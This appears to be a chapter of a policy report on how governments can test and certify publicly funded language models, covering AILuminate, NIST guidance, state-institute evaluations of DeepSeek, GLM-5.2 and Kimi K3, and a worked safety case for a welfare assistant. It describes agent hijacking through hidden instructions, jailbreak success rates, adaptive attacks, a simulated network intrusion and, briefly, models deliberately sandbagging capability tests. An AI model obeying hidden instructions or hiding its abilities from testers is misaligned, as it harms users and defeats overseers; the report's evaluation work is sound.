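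The grades for suicide and self-harm, privacy and crime would be more useful, because some members of the public will ask the chatbot about these subjects. But a grade for the university's bare model wouldn't apply to the ministry's chatbot. Ghosh and colleagues say that an organisation that advertises a result must not change the model's parameters, standing instructions or safety features after the test. A new version of the chatbot counts as untested, and results from a withdrawn version of the benchmark are obsolete. These conditions are stricter than those attached to most official safety claims.

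The chatbot's languages are another problem. MLCommons publishes results for English and French, while Hindi is in development. Its website lists Chinese both as part of the benchmark and as in development. The ministry could get a grade for French but not for its three smaller languages. Even the French grade would rest on rules that the benchmark's developers wrote in American English to fit US cultural norms. For Hindi, MLCommons commissioned 2,000 prompts on hate and sex-related crimes from the Indian organisation Tattle Civic Tech, because its main suppliers had relied on machine translation and a lay understanding of Indian culture. Tattle wrote the prompts with the help of social workers, psychologists and journalists. A public developer could pay for similar work in its own languages.

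AILuminate also tests only single exchanges, and it doesn't imitate a skilled attacker who adapts to the model's replies. In a preliminary study for MLCommons, the company PRISM Eval let a program adjust its attacks, and their effectiveness rose from 8% to 78% in fewer than five steps. Testing with a fixed list of prompts would have missed most of that increase.

MLCommons has a separate jailbreak benchmark, which is still listed as draft version 0.5, although version 1.0 was planned for early 2026. In the draft results, MLCommons graded none of the 39 unnamed systems above Good for security, and none did better under attack than without it. The draft covers only single exchanges in English, and MLCommons warns that the error rates of its automatic grading are not yet suitable for high-stakes decisions. MLCommons' *The Widening Gap Between AI Safety and AI Security* describes a workstream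 on tests of AI agents, which are at an earlier stage.

MLCommons isn't entirely independent of the companies it grades. Employees of Google and Meta helped to write the AILuminate paper, and both companies' models were among the first that MLCommons tested. Companies that sponsored the work could also choose to have their models included. Because the prompts and the jury are secret, outsiders have to trust that MLCommons treats every developer alike. A publicly funded developer not involved in MLCommons might reasonably ask for a sample of its own model's graded answers.

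### NIST's guidance on running benchmarks

The ministry couldn't learn from AILuminate how often its chatbot recommends a dangerous dose, so it would have to commission its own test. The US standards institute NIST has published guidance that an auditor could use to judge the test's quality.

NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation drafted AI 800-2, a document on automated benchmark evaluations of language models. It is meant to make evaluations more valid, transparent and reproducible, according to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which invited comments on the first public draft until 31 March 2026. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) notes that the practices are voluntary. NAAIMES (2026), the international network of state testing bodies, refers evaluators to AI 800-2 for problems in testing agents, such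 as how to set up the isolated environment in which an agent runs.

For the dose test, an auditor taking this approach would examine the test report rather than the chatbot. Validity depends on whether the test questions resemble what patients ask, and whether a pharmacist checked the grading rule. Reproducibility depends on whether the ministry recorded exactly what it tested and how. The auditor could conclude that the ministry ran a sound test, but the guidance offers no certificate and leaves the ministry to decide what failure rate is acceptable.

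A second NIST document, AI 800-3, deals with the statistics. To estimate a model's accuracy beyond a benchmark's own questions, it uses a generalised linear mixed model. In its simplest form, this treats the probability p of a correct answer as

log(p / (1 − p)) = a + b,

where a is the language model's overall level and b reflects how easy the particular question is. The method treats the questions as a random sample from a larger pool, so its error margins include the chance that the tester happened to pick easy ones.

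The difference can be large. Suppose the ministry asks 300 questions ten times each, and the chatbot gives a dangerous dose every time on three of them and never on the others. Its failure rate on these 300 questions is exactly 1%, and repeating the test would give the same result. But because the ministry has tested only 300 different questions, the true rate for all similar questions could be as high as about 2.6%, at 95% confidence. Treating the 3,000 answers as independent would wrongly lower that limit to about 1.4%.

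NIST reports that the method also shows how much of the variation comes from the questions and which questions are hardest. This would help the ministry find the three medicines behind the dangerous answers. NIST demonstrated the method on 22 leading models and three benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning, none of which is a safety test. It would probably be less helpful for very rare failures, because a handful of wrong answers provides little data for a statistical model.

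NIST has also begun running its own tests of models on data that their developers haven't seen, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*. The programme starts with large models that handle both images and text, so the ministry can't yet use it for its text chatbot.

### What each standard would leave unproved

| Standard | Object checked | Who checks | Evidence produced | Gap left for the health chatbot |
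|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | The organisation's management of AI | A certification body, preferably one that follows ISO/IEC 42006 | A certificate with a stated scope, and an audit report | How often the chatbot gives a dangerous dose, and how often attacks succeed |
| ETSI EN 304 223 | Security measures from design to retirement | The organisation itself or an outside assessor | A report on each requirement, records of data origin, and fingerprints of the model files | Harmful answers to ordinary users, the success rate of attacks, and backdoors that nobody has reported |
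| AILuminate | Answers to 12,000 secret prompts | MLCommons | An overall grade and one for each of 12 hazards | Whether doses are correct, three of the four languages, long conversations and skilled attackers |
| NIST AI 800-2 (draft) and AI 800-3 | The design and statistics of a benchmark test | Whoever runs or reviews the test | A test report that others can repeat, with error margins | Whether the measured failure rate is acceptable, and any harm that the test didn't cover |

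## Tests by state institutes: what governments ask of private models

The US government has published more safety tests of Chinese models than India's government has of the models it funds. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards institute NIST, runs the American tests, and Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) does similar work. Both also test American companies' models, sometimes before release. Their methods show what a government can learn about a model it didn't build, and therefore what it could require of the models it funds.

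### The DeepSeek evaluation

On 30 September 2025, CAISI published results for three open-weight models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek: R1, R1-0528 and V3.1. It compared them with four American models: OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, CAISI used 19 benchmarks, including private ones built with universities and other federal agencies.

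One test measured agent hijacking, a form of prompt injection that hides instructions to an AI agent in material such as an email or a web page. Agents based on R1-0528, the most secure of the three DeepSeek models, were on average 12 times as likely to follow the hidden instructions as agents based on leading American models. In a simulated environment, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole login details.

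Another test combined openly malicious requests with a common jailbreak. R1-0528 responded to 94% of the requests, while the American models responded to 8%.

The jailbreak result is more useful to a buyer than the ratio of 12 because it gives actual rates. A ratio of 12 could mean 12% against 1%, or 96% against 8%, and a model with a 12% rate might be usable with a good guardrail while one with a 96% rate would not. Since DeepSeek's rate can't exceed 100%, the ratio does imply that the American average was at most about 8.3%.

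NIST also reported that the DeepSeek models repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did. Outsiders could test in the same way whether a publicly funded model repeats its own government's claims.

### Doubts about the comparison

The results were politically useful. Under President Trump's AI Action Plan, the centre had to evaluate Chinese models, and the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said the report showed that "American AI dominates". The South China Morning Post's *Tech war* (2025) highlighted the label "adversary AI". A government that promotes its country's AI companies has a stake in such a comparison, much as South Korea's ministry has in its contest.

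The finding on cost depends on the choice of American model. One US model cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek's best for similar performance, and Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) identifies it as GPT-5 mini. Comparing models that perform similarly is reasonable, but the result doesn't show how DeepSeek's cost compares with the full GPT-5's.

A more serious problem with the safety comparison is that CAISI may have tested some American models with guardrails but DeepSeek's without them. *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025) explains that CAISI ran DeepSeek's models on its own computers instead of using the company's online service. GPT-5 and Opus 4 are closed, so testers normally reach them through an online service, where the developer may also run guardrails. Those guardrails could account for some of the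 gap between 94% and 8%. The open-weight gpt-oss would be a fairer comparison, but NIST's summary gives one figure for all the American models.

The 94% figure is still a useful warning for anyone who plans to download R1-0528 and run it without a guardrail. It is weaker evidence about Chinese models in general, because every comparison model was American. In the Seoul study, models from France and Sweden also complied with more than half of the jailbreaks.

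### Later tests of open-weight models

CAISI later tested Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, in November 2025 and DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026. It estimated that V4 Pro was about eight months behind the leading models in ability.

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), published in July, explains its safety tests in more detail. GLM-5.2 is an open-weight model from another Chinese company. CAISI tested it for hijacking by having it work as an agent with invented emails, calendar entries and documents. Like an attacker who practices beforehand, the testers tried 31 publicly known attacks on a practice set, selected the best one for each model and situation, and measured how often that attack worked on new examples.

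None of the public attacks hijacked GLM-5.2. The centre then used a program that kept adapting its attacks to the model. GLM-5.2 resisted these attacks for longer than other open-weight models, but not as long as the closed American ones. The adaptive test is more informative, and NIST had already concluded from earlier experiments that hijacking tests need to adapt.

In tests of misuse, GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 hacking requests with a clearly stated malicious purpose, even when the testers used the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. But when they asked it to work as an agent and develop exploits, which are programs that take advantage of a software flaw, it refused none of the ten tasks. Its refusals seem to depend on whether the user admits to a malicious purpose, which criminals have good reason to hide. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often, and in more detail,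 than the American models.

Thirty requests are also too few to establish a low failure rate.

CAISI discloses the same mismatch that affected the DeepSeek comparison. In the security and refusal tests, it used the public versions of the American models, with their developers' filters on, but ran GLM-5.2 from the downloaded file. It warns that tests through Z.ai's own service might give different results. It treats its misuse results as a lower bound because users can remove the model's refusals.

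### Running the same tests on a national model

A government could run this kind of test on any open-weight model it had funded. CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 from Hugging Face, a public website for sharing models, and ran it on its own cloud servers. It reproduced two benchmark results published by the developer, Z.ai, to check that it had set the model up properly. It didn't need Z.ai's permission. India could do the same with Sarvam's models once they are available under open licences, as could South Korea with K-EXAONE 2.0.

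Only some of the test materials are public. Anyone can get ExploitBench, which tests whether models can exploit 41 real flaws in a component of the Chrome browser, and CTF-Archive, a set of 285 hacking puzzles. But CAISI keeps its hijacking test and its 30 malicious requests private, so another government would have to get CAISI's help or write its own versions.

An industry alternative, Model Risk Bench, appeared in December 2026. The chip company NVIDIA developed it with Microsoft and others, and it is free to download, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA and Microsoft Develop New AI Risk Controls for Open Models* (2026). A related public ranking includes legitimate requests as well as harmful ones, so it should reveal which models refuse too many legitimate requests. A ministry could start with these tools, though it would be relying on companies that sell AI products to define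 the risks.

Scores are comparable only if the set-up is the same. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% on ExploitBench in CAISI's report of 8 July 2026 and 24% in a joint British and American assessment two weeks later. If one agency's figure can shift by 2.6 points, a ministry shouldn't give much weight to a difference of two or three points between its own result and CAISI's.

The hijacking test would probably be the most valuable for a public model. An attacker who wants help with hacking can choose a more capable model, but one who wants to interfere with a canton's translations has to attack whichever model the canton uses. Refusals need to be tested differently. The American government's CAISI left the models' trained refusals in place, while the Swiss developers of Apertus ran a tougher test, removing the refusals to see what a determined attacker could get.

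### Testing before release

Testing a closed model before its release requires the developer's cooperation. In the United States and Britain, developers cooperate under voluntary agreements. OpenAI and Anthropic, for example, agreed in August 2024 to give the American centre access to major new models before and after release. As of August 2026, South Korea's institute had tested only released models.

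Developers also give the institutes versions of their models with some safeguards switched off. For its GLM-5.2 report, CAISI measured the abilities of Anthropic's Mythos Preview and Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 without the separate filters around the models, although the models could still refuse requests. If a filter blocks a hacking task, the tester can't see whether the model could have completed it, and so can't tell what would happen if somebody got past the filter.

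The institutes concentrate on severe dangers, such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons. For instance, the American centre's first benchmark with the company Scale AI has 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be used for good or harm. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports that Scale tested about 30 leading models on it. The best answered roughly 67% correctly, and models usually answered even when they recognised that a question could be dangerous. This kind of test could show whether a model helps a novice make a poison, but not whether it gives parents the wrong dose of a children's medicine.

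Moonshot AI released another model, Kimi K3, on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish its parameters by 27 July. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) appeared on 23 July. The two institutes ran only a selection of tests because of the way the model was hosted. A government could also offer a new model through its own website first, but it should give outside testers more than a week and publish the parameters only after they have finished.

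### The 32-step network attack

The Kimi K3 assessment includes "The Last Ones", a simulated attack on a company network of about 20 computers in four sections. The model starts with access to the network and has to copy sensitive data from a protected internal database. A human expert would need roughly 20 hours to do this.

The attack has 32 steps, grouped into nine milestones. The model has to explore the network, exploit software flaws, steal passwords and move from one computer to the next. It also has to work out how an unfamiliar program functions. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* describes another task, compromising the system through which the company builds its software. Later steps take longer and need more specialist knowledge, so reaching step 16 doesn't mean the model has done half the work.

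The model controls a computer running Kali Linux, which includes a standard collection of hacking tools. According to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), each run can use up to 100 million tokens, and the software condenses earlier work so the model can continue. That study used five runs per model, while the institutes used ten for Kimi K3.

| Model | Average step reached, out of 32 | Complete attacks |
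|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 11 | Not given |
| Kimi K3 | 17 | 1 of 10 |
| Most capable US models | 28.5 | 6 of 10 and 7 of 10 for the best two |

Ten runs leave a lot of uncertainty. At 95% confidence, one success in ten is consistent with a true success rate from about 0.3% to 45%, and seven in ten with a rate from about 35% to 93%. The difference between the models is still probably real, because a gap that large would occur by chance only about 2% of the time if both were equally good.

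At a 10% success rate, at least one of ten independent attempts would succeed about 65% of the time. In a real network, though, a failed attempt might alert someone. The simulation has no defenders, doesn't penalise actions that would set off an alarm and contains a deliberate route to the data. UK AISI and CAISI conclude that Kimi K3 can attack small, poorly defended company systems on its own if someone directs it to and provides the initial access.

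The American models did this with their filters off, so an ordinary customer would find it harder to use them for such an attack. Kimi K3's safeguards did nothing to stop it.

A low score on this test is a good result for a public model. Apertus 1.5 would probably score low, since Orange Cyberdefense found it of limited use for hacking.

### Tests that companies can decline and governments can hide

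Under voluntary arrangements, the institutes depend on companies' goodwill. Britain is especially exposed because most leading models are American, and in autumn 2026 its access to some of them came into doubt.

The United States has tried to formalise testing. On 3 August 2026 the White House said it had finalised a voluntary framework for testing the hacking abilities of advanced models, but it did not publish the document, the measures or a starting date (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). The framework was still secret on 10 September (CBS News, 2026, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*).

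The framework reportedly left out open-weight models at first. Ten days after the announcement, PYMNTS's *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models in Risk File* (2026) reported that the White House was preparing to include powerful open-weight models. Including them would make sense, because testing before release matters most when the release can't be undone.

The American centre, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), has become less open. By August it had stopped publishing its reports on how safely models perform, and Congress was asking why. Two former officials said that its staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Critics fear that politicians could alter or suppress its findings, while others think that being closer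 to the president could bring it more influence and money. It has no permanent director and receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets.

Its unpublished tests could still help a company fix a dangerous fault before release, but they can't give the public assurance.

New York has responded with its own testing programme, which will involve more than 80 scientists. Engadget's *New York will independently test AI models* points out that the scientists can study only what companies disclose publicly. This would restrict them much less with a fully open model like Apertus.

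### The joint tests in ten languages

The American tests described so far show little about how models behave in other languages, even though those languages are often the main reason for funding a national model. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes a joint exercise in which the international network of state testing bodies examined this directly. Institutes from Singapore, Japan, Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Kenya, South Korea and Britain took part, but the United States did not.

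The institutes tested two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2, in Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu. They started with 699 English prompts, 400 of them from AILuminate, covering privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, non-violent crime and jailbreaking. People and software translated the prompts into the other nine languages, and native speakers checked the translations, though some languages got only part of the set. Singapore's institute ran the tests in every language. Another AI model judged each answer, then people reviewed it, and the human verdict counted if the two disagreed.

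On average, 85.1% of one model's answers and 73.7% of the other's were acceptable, meaning safe and relevant. Vij and colleagues don't reveal which model was which. The models did slightly worse in most other languages than in English, but every language was within about 10 to 15 percentage points of English. They also did worse in Mandarin and Japanese, so the gap wasn't limited to languages with little training text.

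Some differences were larger than the averages suggest. The models did worst on jailbreaks, and in Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili at least one model handled only about half of them acceptably. In Kiswahili, the two models differed by up to 31 points on a single type of harm. On privacy, English was less safe than the best other language, by about 8 points for one model and 14 points for the other. A developer therefore can't estimate a model's safety in Kiswahili by subtracting a fixed amount from its English score.

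The automated judge was much less reliable in some languages than in others:

| Language | Answers on which the AI judge and people disagreed |
|---|---|
| Japanese | 18.9% |
| Telugu | 15.0% |
| Mandarin | 10.6% |
| Farsi | 8.9% |
| French | 8.3% |
| Korean | 6.7% |
| Cantonese, English, Kiswahili and Malay | 5% or less |

Most often, the judge and the human reviewer disagreed because an answer began with a warning but then gave harmful information. The judge accepted such answers because of the warning. For example, one user asked about running a DNA test on a lock of a named person's hair. The model explained what the test would need and advised consulting a lawyer. The judge accepted this answer, but the human reviewer did not.

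Such errors make a model look safer than it is. Suppose a model fails on 20% of prompts in Telugu, and the judge is wrong about 15% of all answers. If every error is a harmful answer accepted as safe, the reported failure rate is only 5%. Not all the errors in the joint test were of this kind, but a ministry that relies on an AI judge should have fluent speakers check a sample in every language. The table gives no simple rule for which languages need this check most, as the judge did worst in Japanese and relatively well in Kiswahili.

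Vij and colleagues call their findings indicative. They used results from a single run in each language, and most languages had few reviewers. Canada's institute translated the Cantonese prompts for Hong Kong but judged the answers by the laws and culture of Hong Kong immigrants in Canada, and some prompts no longer described anything wrong. Vij and colleagues recommend adapting prompts to each culture instead of translating them literally.

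India did not take part, although Telugu is one of its major languages. The network has published the prompts and the testing software, so India's government could run the same prompts on the models it funds.

Taking part in a joint test doesn't guarantee that a country can run one itself. In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) examined the network's three published exercises and found that the institutes in charge also ran the models. Kenya's researchers progressed from judging answers to writing tests on fraud, phishing and impersonation for a 2025 exercise on AI agents. But Adan and colleagues found no record that Kenya had run a model in any of the three exercises. They argue that independent evaluators need the freedom to choose their methods and publish their findings, the ability to run and repeat the tests, and enough reliable support to continue.

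A country that has trained its own model already has the model file and access to powerful computers, so it could meet the technical part of that standard more easily than Kenya could. It would still have to let its testers publish unfavorable findings about a model the government had paid for.

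## A safety case for a public model, worked through

Even when a government lets its testers publish freely, they produce separate results on refusals, languages and attacks, and someone has to decide whether those results together justify putting the model into public service. Engineers in several older industries use safety cases to help them make that decision. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. To turn good test results into a safety case, someone must explain why those results are enough.

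### Nuclear plants, railways and military aircraft

In Britain, the licence for a nuclear site requires the operator to produce an adequate safety case for any operation that may affect safety. The Office for Nuclear Regulation's *The Purpose, Scope, and Content of Safety Cases* (2022), a guide for inspectors, calls for a clear "trail from safety claims through arguments to evidence". The operator has to identify the hazards systematically, state the limits within which the plant is safe to run, and show that the risks are as low as reasonably practicable. Under this last test, an operator that has met a fixed target must still reduce the risks further if it reasonably can. At the design stage the safety case consists mostly of intentions and principles, but an operating plant needs detailed evidence.

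Operators of public transport and defence equipment have similar duties in Britain, Norway, Australia and New Zealand, according to AmSECT, a professional society in medical technology. Since October 2023 Britain has also required safety cases for high-rise housing, following the Grenfell Tower fire, which killed 72 people.

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposes the same approach for developers of the most advanced AI models, and takes "safe enough" to mean that a system poses no unacceptable risk. Its definition of a developer leaves out organisations that build products on someone else's model. A public service needs a case for the finished product as well, because the ministry's guardrail, documents and staff all affect what citizens receive.

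### The parts of the argument

A safety case begins with a top claim about one system in one use. Its writers divide this claim into sub-claims, often one for each hazard, and support each with evidence. They also write down why the evidence supports the sub-claim. If the evidence comes from a set of test questions, they have to explain why those questions resemble the ones that real users ask.

A good case also lists the findings that would undermine it, which safety engineers call defeaters. Some defeaters show that a claim is false, such as a test in which the system fails too often. Others make the evidence worthless without showing that the claim is false, such as the discovery that the developer trained the model on the test questions. Naming the defeaters before testing starts makes it harder to explain away a bad result.

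The step from the sub-claims to the top claim needs its own argument. If the safety case omits a hazard, the top claim can be false even when every sub-claim is true.

### A welfare assistant in four languages

Suppose a country with four official languages pays for an open-weight model with 30 billion parameters. Its welfare agency uses the model in an online assistant that answers questions about benefits. The assistant looks up the agency's current rules before it answers. People can upload letters and ask what they mean, and those who sign in can ask about their own claim. The assistant can't change a claim, make a payment or send a message.

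The agency's top claim might read:

"For 12 months from launch, version 1 of the assistant, with its guardrail on, poses no unacceptable risk to people who ask it about welfare benefits in any of the four official languages. The model inside it adds no unacceptable risk of serious crime, even when used by people who download it."

The table divides this claim among five hazards. All the thresholds are invented, and a real agency would have to defend its own.

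| Hazard | Threshold | Evidence | Who produces it | Finding that defeats the claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong advice | Fewer than 1 in 100 answers seriously wrong, in each language | 1,000 realistic questions in each language | The national audit office, with welfare advisers as graders | Five or more seriously wrong answers in any language |
| Unequal treatment between languages | No language more than 3 percentage points below the best for correct answers | The same 1,000 questions in all four languages | The audit office, with native speakers as graders | A gap that could be above 3 points, at 95% confidence |
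| Leaks of personal data | No access to another person's record; fewer than 1 in 1,000 planted records reproduced | A review of the access controls, and attempts to extract 3,000 planted records | An outside security firm | Another person's record in any session, or one planted record in an answer |
| Instructions hidden in documents | No repeatable attack found in ten working days | Attacks through uploaded letters and forms | A hired red team | One attack that works repeatedly |
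| Help with serious crime | No meaningful help beyond what existing open-weight models give | Tests of the model with its refusals removed | Government specialists in weapons and cyberattacks | A dangerous task that the model makes easier and the existing models don't |

**Wrong advice.** An answer is seriously wrong if someone who followed it could miss out on money they are entitled to, miss a deadline, or claim money they would later have to repay. The agency draws the test questions from real enquiries, with names removed, and the audit office keeps the selection secret from the developer.

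The limit of five errors comes from the same calculation as for a run without failures, adjusted to allow a few. If exactly 1% of answers were seriously wrong, a test of 1,000 independent questions would produce four or fewer errors only about 3% of the time. The test therefore supports the claim at 95% confidence only if it produces four or fewer errors. An assistant with a true error rate of 0.5%, half the threshold, would still fail in any one language more than half the time, so the agency needs a system with an error rate well below the 1% it promises.

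A million questions a year could produce almost 10,000 seriously wrong answers at a rate just under 1%, and the agency has to argue that this is acceptable. It could put the same questions to its telephone staff and show that they make more mistakes. It would still have to adopt reasonable improvements under the nuclear regulator's test, such as a link to the official rule under every answer and an easy way to reach a person.

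The developer's general test scores wouldn't support this claim. A welfare assistant that relied on its model's memory would probably be far above the threshold, given how often Apertus 1.5 gave false answers to short factual questions. The evidence has to come from tests of the complete system, including the part that looks up the rules. If parliament changes a benefit and the agency doesn't update the rules the assistant uses, the test results no longer apply.

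**Unequal treatment between languages.** An assistant could meet the 1% threshold in every language and still serve some citizens worse, for example by giving vague answers or refusing to help. Evaluators therefore test this claim by counting correct, usable answers.

Asking the same questions in every language makes the comparison more precise. Suppose the assistant answers 920 of 1,000 questions correctly in the largest language and 910 in the smallest, a gap of one percentage point. If the auditors treat these as two unrelated samples, the true gap could be as large as just over 3 points at 95% confidence, and the claim fails. If they instead compare the answers question by question, and find 50 that were right only in the largest language and 40 that were right only in the smallest, the upper limit falls to about 2.6 points and the claim passes.

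Speakers of a minority language may have different problems, such as benefits earned partly across a border, so each language needs some questions of its own in addition to the translated ones. People should grade the answers, because an AI judge that is less reliable in some languages, as one was in the state institutes' joint test, could create a false gap between languages or hide a real one.

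**Leaks of personal data.** The argument that the model won't leak other people's records depends more on the system's design than on test questions. A program outside the model checks whether the requested record belongs to the person who has signed in, and blocks the request if it doesn't. If that program works, the model can't fetch anyone else's record, whatever instructions it receives. The security firm reads the program's code and tries to bypass it.

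A model can also repeat personal details from its training data. To measure this, the developer adds invented records of 3,000 people to the training data, and the security firm later tries to extract them. If the firm extracts none, then with 95% confidence, at most about 0.1% of such records are extractable by the methods tried. Some of the invented records should appear in more than one layout, because varied layouts weakened Apertus's protection against memorisation.

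This test has to begin before training, so an agency that adopts a finished model can't run it. The claim would also fail if someone at the agency trained an updated version on citizens' conversations, because nobody would have tested whether that version repeats them.

**Instructions hidden in documents.** A fraudster might email people a form that promises extra money and suggest they ask the official assistant about it. White text on the form's white background could instruct the assistant to recommend calling the fraudster's phone number. Victims would then get the number from a government website.

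An average success rate is a poor threshold here. Even if only one attack in a hundred works reliably, the fraudster can find it by trial and error and send it to thousands of people, so one repeatable attack is enough to defeat the claim. The red team also has to adapt its attacks to the assistant's replies, because a fixed list of public attacks can make a model look safer than it is, as it would have for GLM-5.2.

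The agency can strengthen this claim by limiting what a successful attack can achieve. Its guardrail could delete any telephone number or web address that isn't on an official list. The assistant also can't make payments or change bank details, which protects citizens even if an attacker manipulates the model.

### The inability and marginal-risk arguments

For serious crimes such as building a chemical weapon, the agency can't wait for failures and count them. It can instead use two arguments that don't depend on the model's refusals.

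The inability argument is that the model is too weak to do the harm. Specialists work out which tasks a criminal would need help with. They then remove the model's refusals, give it suitable tools and good instructions, and test whether it can do those tasks. If it still fails, an ordinary criminal probably won't succeed with it either.

A modest public model is a good candidate for this argument. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, wrote its template *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI* for developers whose models are less capable than the leading ones. Under the template, these developers start with preliminary evaluations that need few resources, and frontier measures apply only to more capable models. A national laboratory could use this approach to save its weapons specialists' time. The Apertus team already relies on a version of the inability argument when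 it describes limited ability as the main defence against malicious use.

The argument becomes harder to make as models improve. Anthropic has sketched safety cases for a hypothetical model whose developers can't rule out that it could cause a catastrophe, or that it could deliberately do badly on tests of its abilities. A low score might mean that such a model is hiding what it can do. This is unlikely to be a problem for a 30-billion-parameter welfare model in the near future. A more ordinary worry is that the testers are less skilled or less patient than a real criminal and so underestimate what the model can do.

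The marginal-risk argument is that the model adds little to what criminals can already get. If anyone can download a more capable open-weight model with its refusals removed, a weaker national model hardly changes what a criminal can do. Private developers also consider what a new model adds. According to OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company prioritizes abilities whose risks meet five criteria, including that the risk is "net new".

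Developers can use this argument to excuse a gradual increase in danger. Suppose 2% of would-be attackers succeed with existing models, and each new model raises that figure by 0.1 percentage points. Ten successive developers could truthfully say that their own model added almost nothing, but by the end 3% would succeed. A government can limit the problem by comparing every new model with those available on a stated date, and by publicly naming those earlier models.

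The comparison also has to cover the right languages. A national model may write much better than its foreign rivals in a small official language, since that is often why it was funded. It might add nothing to a criminal's knowledge of chemistry but write far more convincing fraudulent letters in that language. The specialists should therefore test fraud in all four languages rather than rely on an English comparison.

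Neither argument helps with wrong advice. A weak model is more likely to misread a benefit rule, so inability makes that hazard worse. People can get bad advice from other models too, but they have more reason to trust an official service. The arguments also fail for leaks, because even a weak model can repeat a stranger's address, and no other open-weight model has the agency's records. A ministry that says its model is "too small to be dangerous" may be right about nerve agents but wrong about most of the harms its citizens will experience.

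Fine-tuning can undermine both arguments. Someone could download the model and cheaply train it on a stronger model's worked solutions until it completes a task that the original failed. The specialists can test for this by fine-tuning a copy with about as much money and data as a capable criminal might have, and the safety case should include how much fine-tuning they did.

Added tools can have the same effect without changing the model. A model that can't produce a chemical procedure unaided might find it with a search engine, and one that writes faulty attack code might correct it if it can run the code and read the error messages. Tools also affect the other claims. If the agency let the assistant submit forms, a wrong answer about someone's income could become a false claim in that person's name. The case should therefore list the tools it covers and lapse when the agency adds another.

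### Safety cases in current AI practice

The UK AI Security Institute has helped write templates for AI safety cases, including one from 2024 for an inability argument about cyberattacks. The template starts with the ways an attacker might use a model, turns them into test tasks, and connects the results to a claim that the model's abilities pose no unacceptable risk. A public developer could follow the same steps for the crime claim in the welfare example, but would need to write its own arguments about advice and languages.

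On 29 September 2026, two months after its agents had attacked the company Hugging Face, OpenAI published a post called "Towards safety cases for frontier AI training". It proposes that developers submit a structured safety argument before they train an advanced model by reinforcement learning. IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* reports that several senior managers, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, would review the argument, and that each should be able to veto the training run. If nobody responded to a serious safety alert in time, the run would pause automatically.

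The post covers only reinforcement learning, not the use of a finished model inside or outside the company. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, OpenAI calls safety cases "an aspirational north star" and acknowledges that it is hard to make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Zvi Mowshowitz welcomes the post's guidelines but doubts that following all of them would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI. He also wants developers to record an incident whenever a model attempts something forbidden, even if the safeguards stop it.

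In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, OpenAI reports that it has since introduced safety cases and requires a safety review before a model moves from research to use by employees, and again before public release. On 30 November it proposed that all developers demonstrate sufficient safeguards before building more powerful systems, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026).

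None of the documents discussed so far for the Indian, Swiss, South Korean and Emirati models is a safety case. The Apertus team came closest, but it did not set a tolerated failure rate for each harm or name the findings that would have stopped the release. It also could not have written a complete case for a welfare office or a hospital, because only the organisation that runs the service knows who will use it and which guardrail will be in place.

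### The Nimrod inquiry and independent challenge

The main objection to safety cases is that the people who write them usually want the system approved, so they gather evidence in its favour and then stop looking. This happened with the safety case for a British military aircraft.

On 2 September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan after fuel leaked onto a hot pipe, and all 14 people on board died. The aircraft had a safety case, but Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official inquiry, found that a careful one would have identified the danger and prevented the loss.

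According to Haddon-Cave (2009), in *The Nimrod Review*, the manufacturer BAE Systems drew up Nimrod's safety case with a Ministry of Defence team, and the defence technology company QinetiQ acted as independent adviser. The London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance* reports that the work took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000. Most of those involved assumed that the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years, according to the inquiry's report, quoted in Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*. Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities* explains that their task was to show from old documents that the aircraft was safe, rather than to look for gaps.

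In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, a speech to nuclear engineers, Haddon-Cave (2017) adds that the people who wrote the Nimrod safety case had not properly dealt with 40% of the risks, including the fatal one. They had not consulted the crews and engineers who worked with the aircraft, few of whom knew that the safety case existed. Officials signed off the safety case during a slide presentation.

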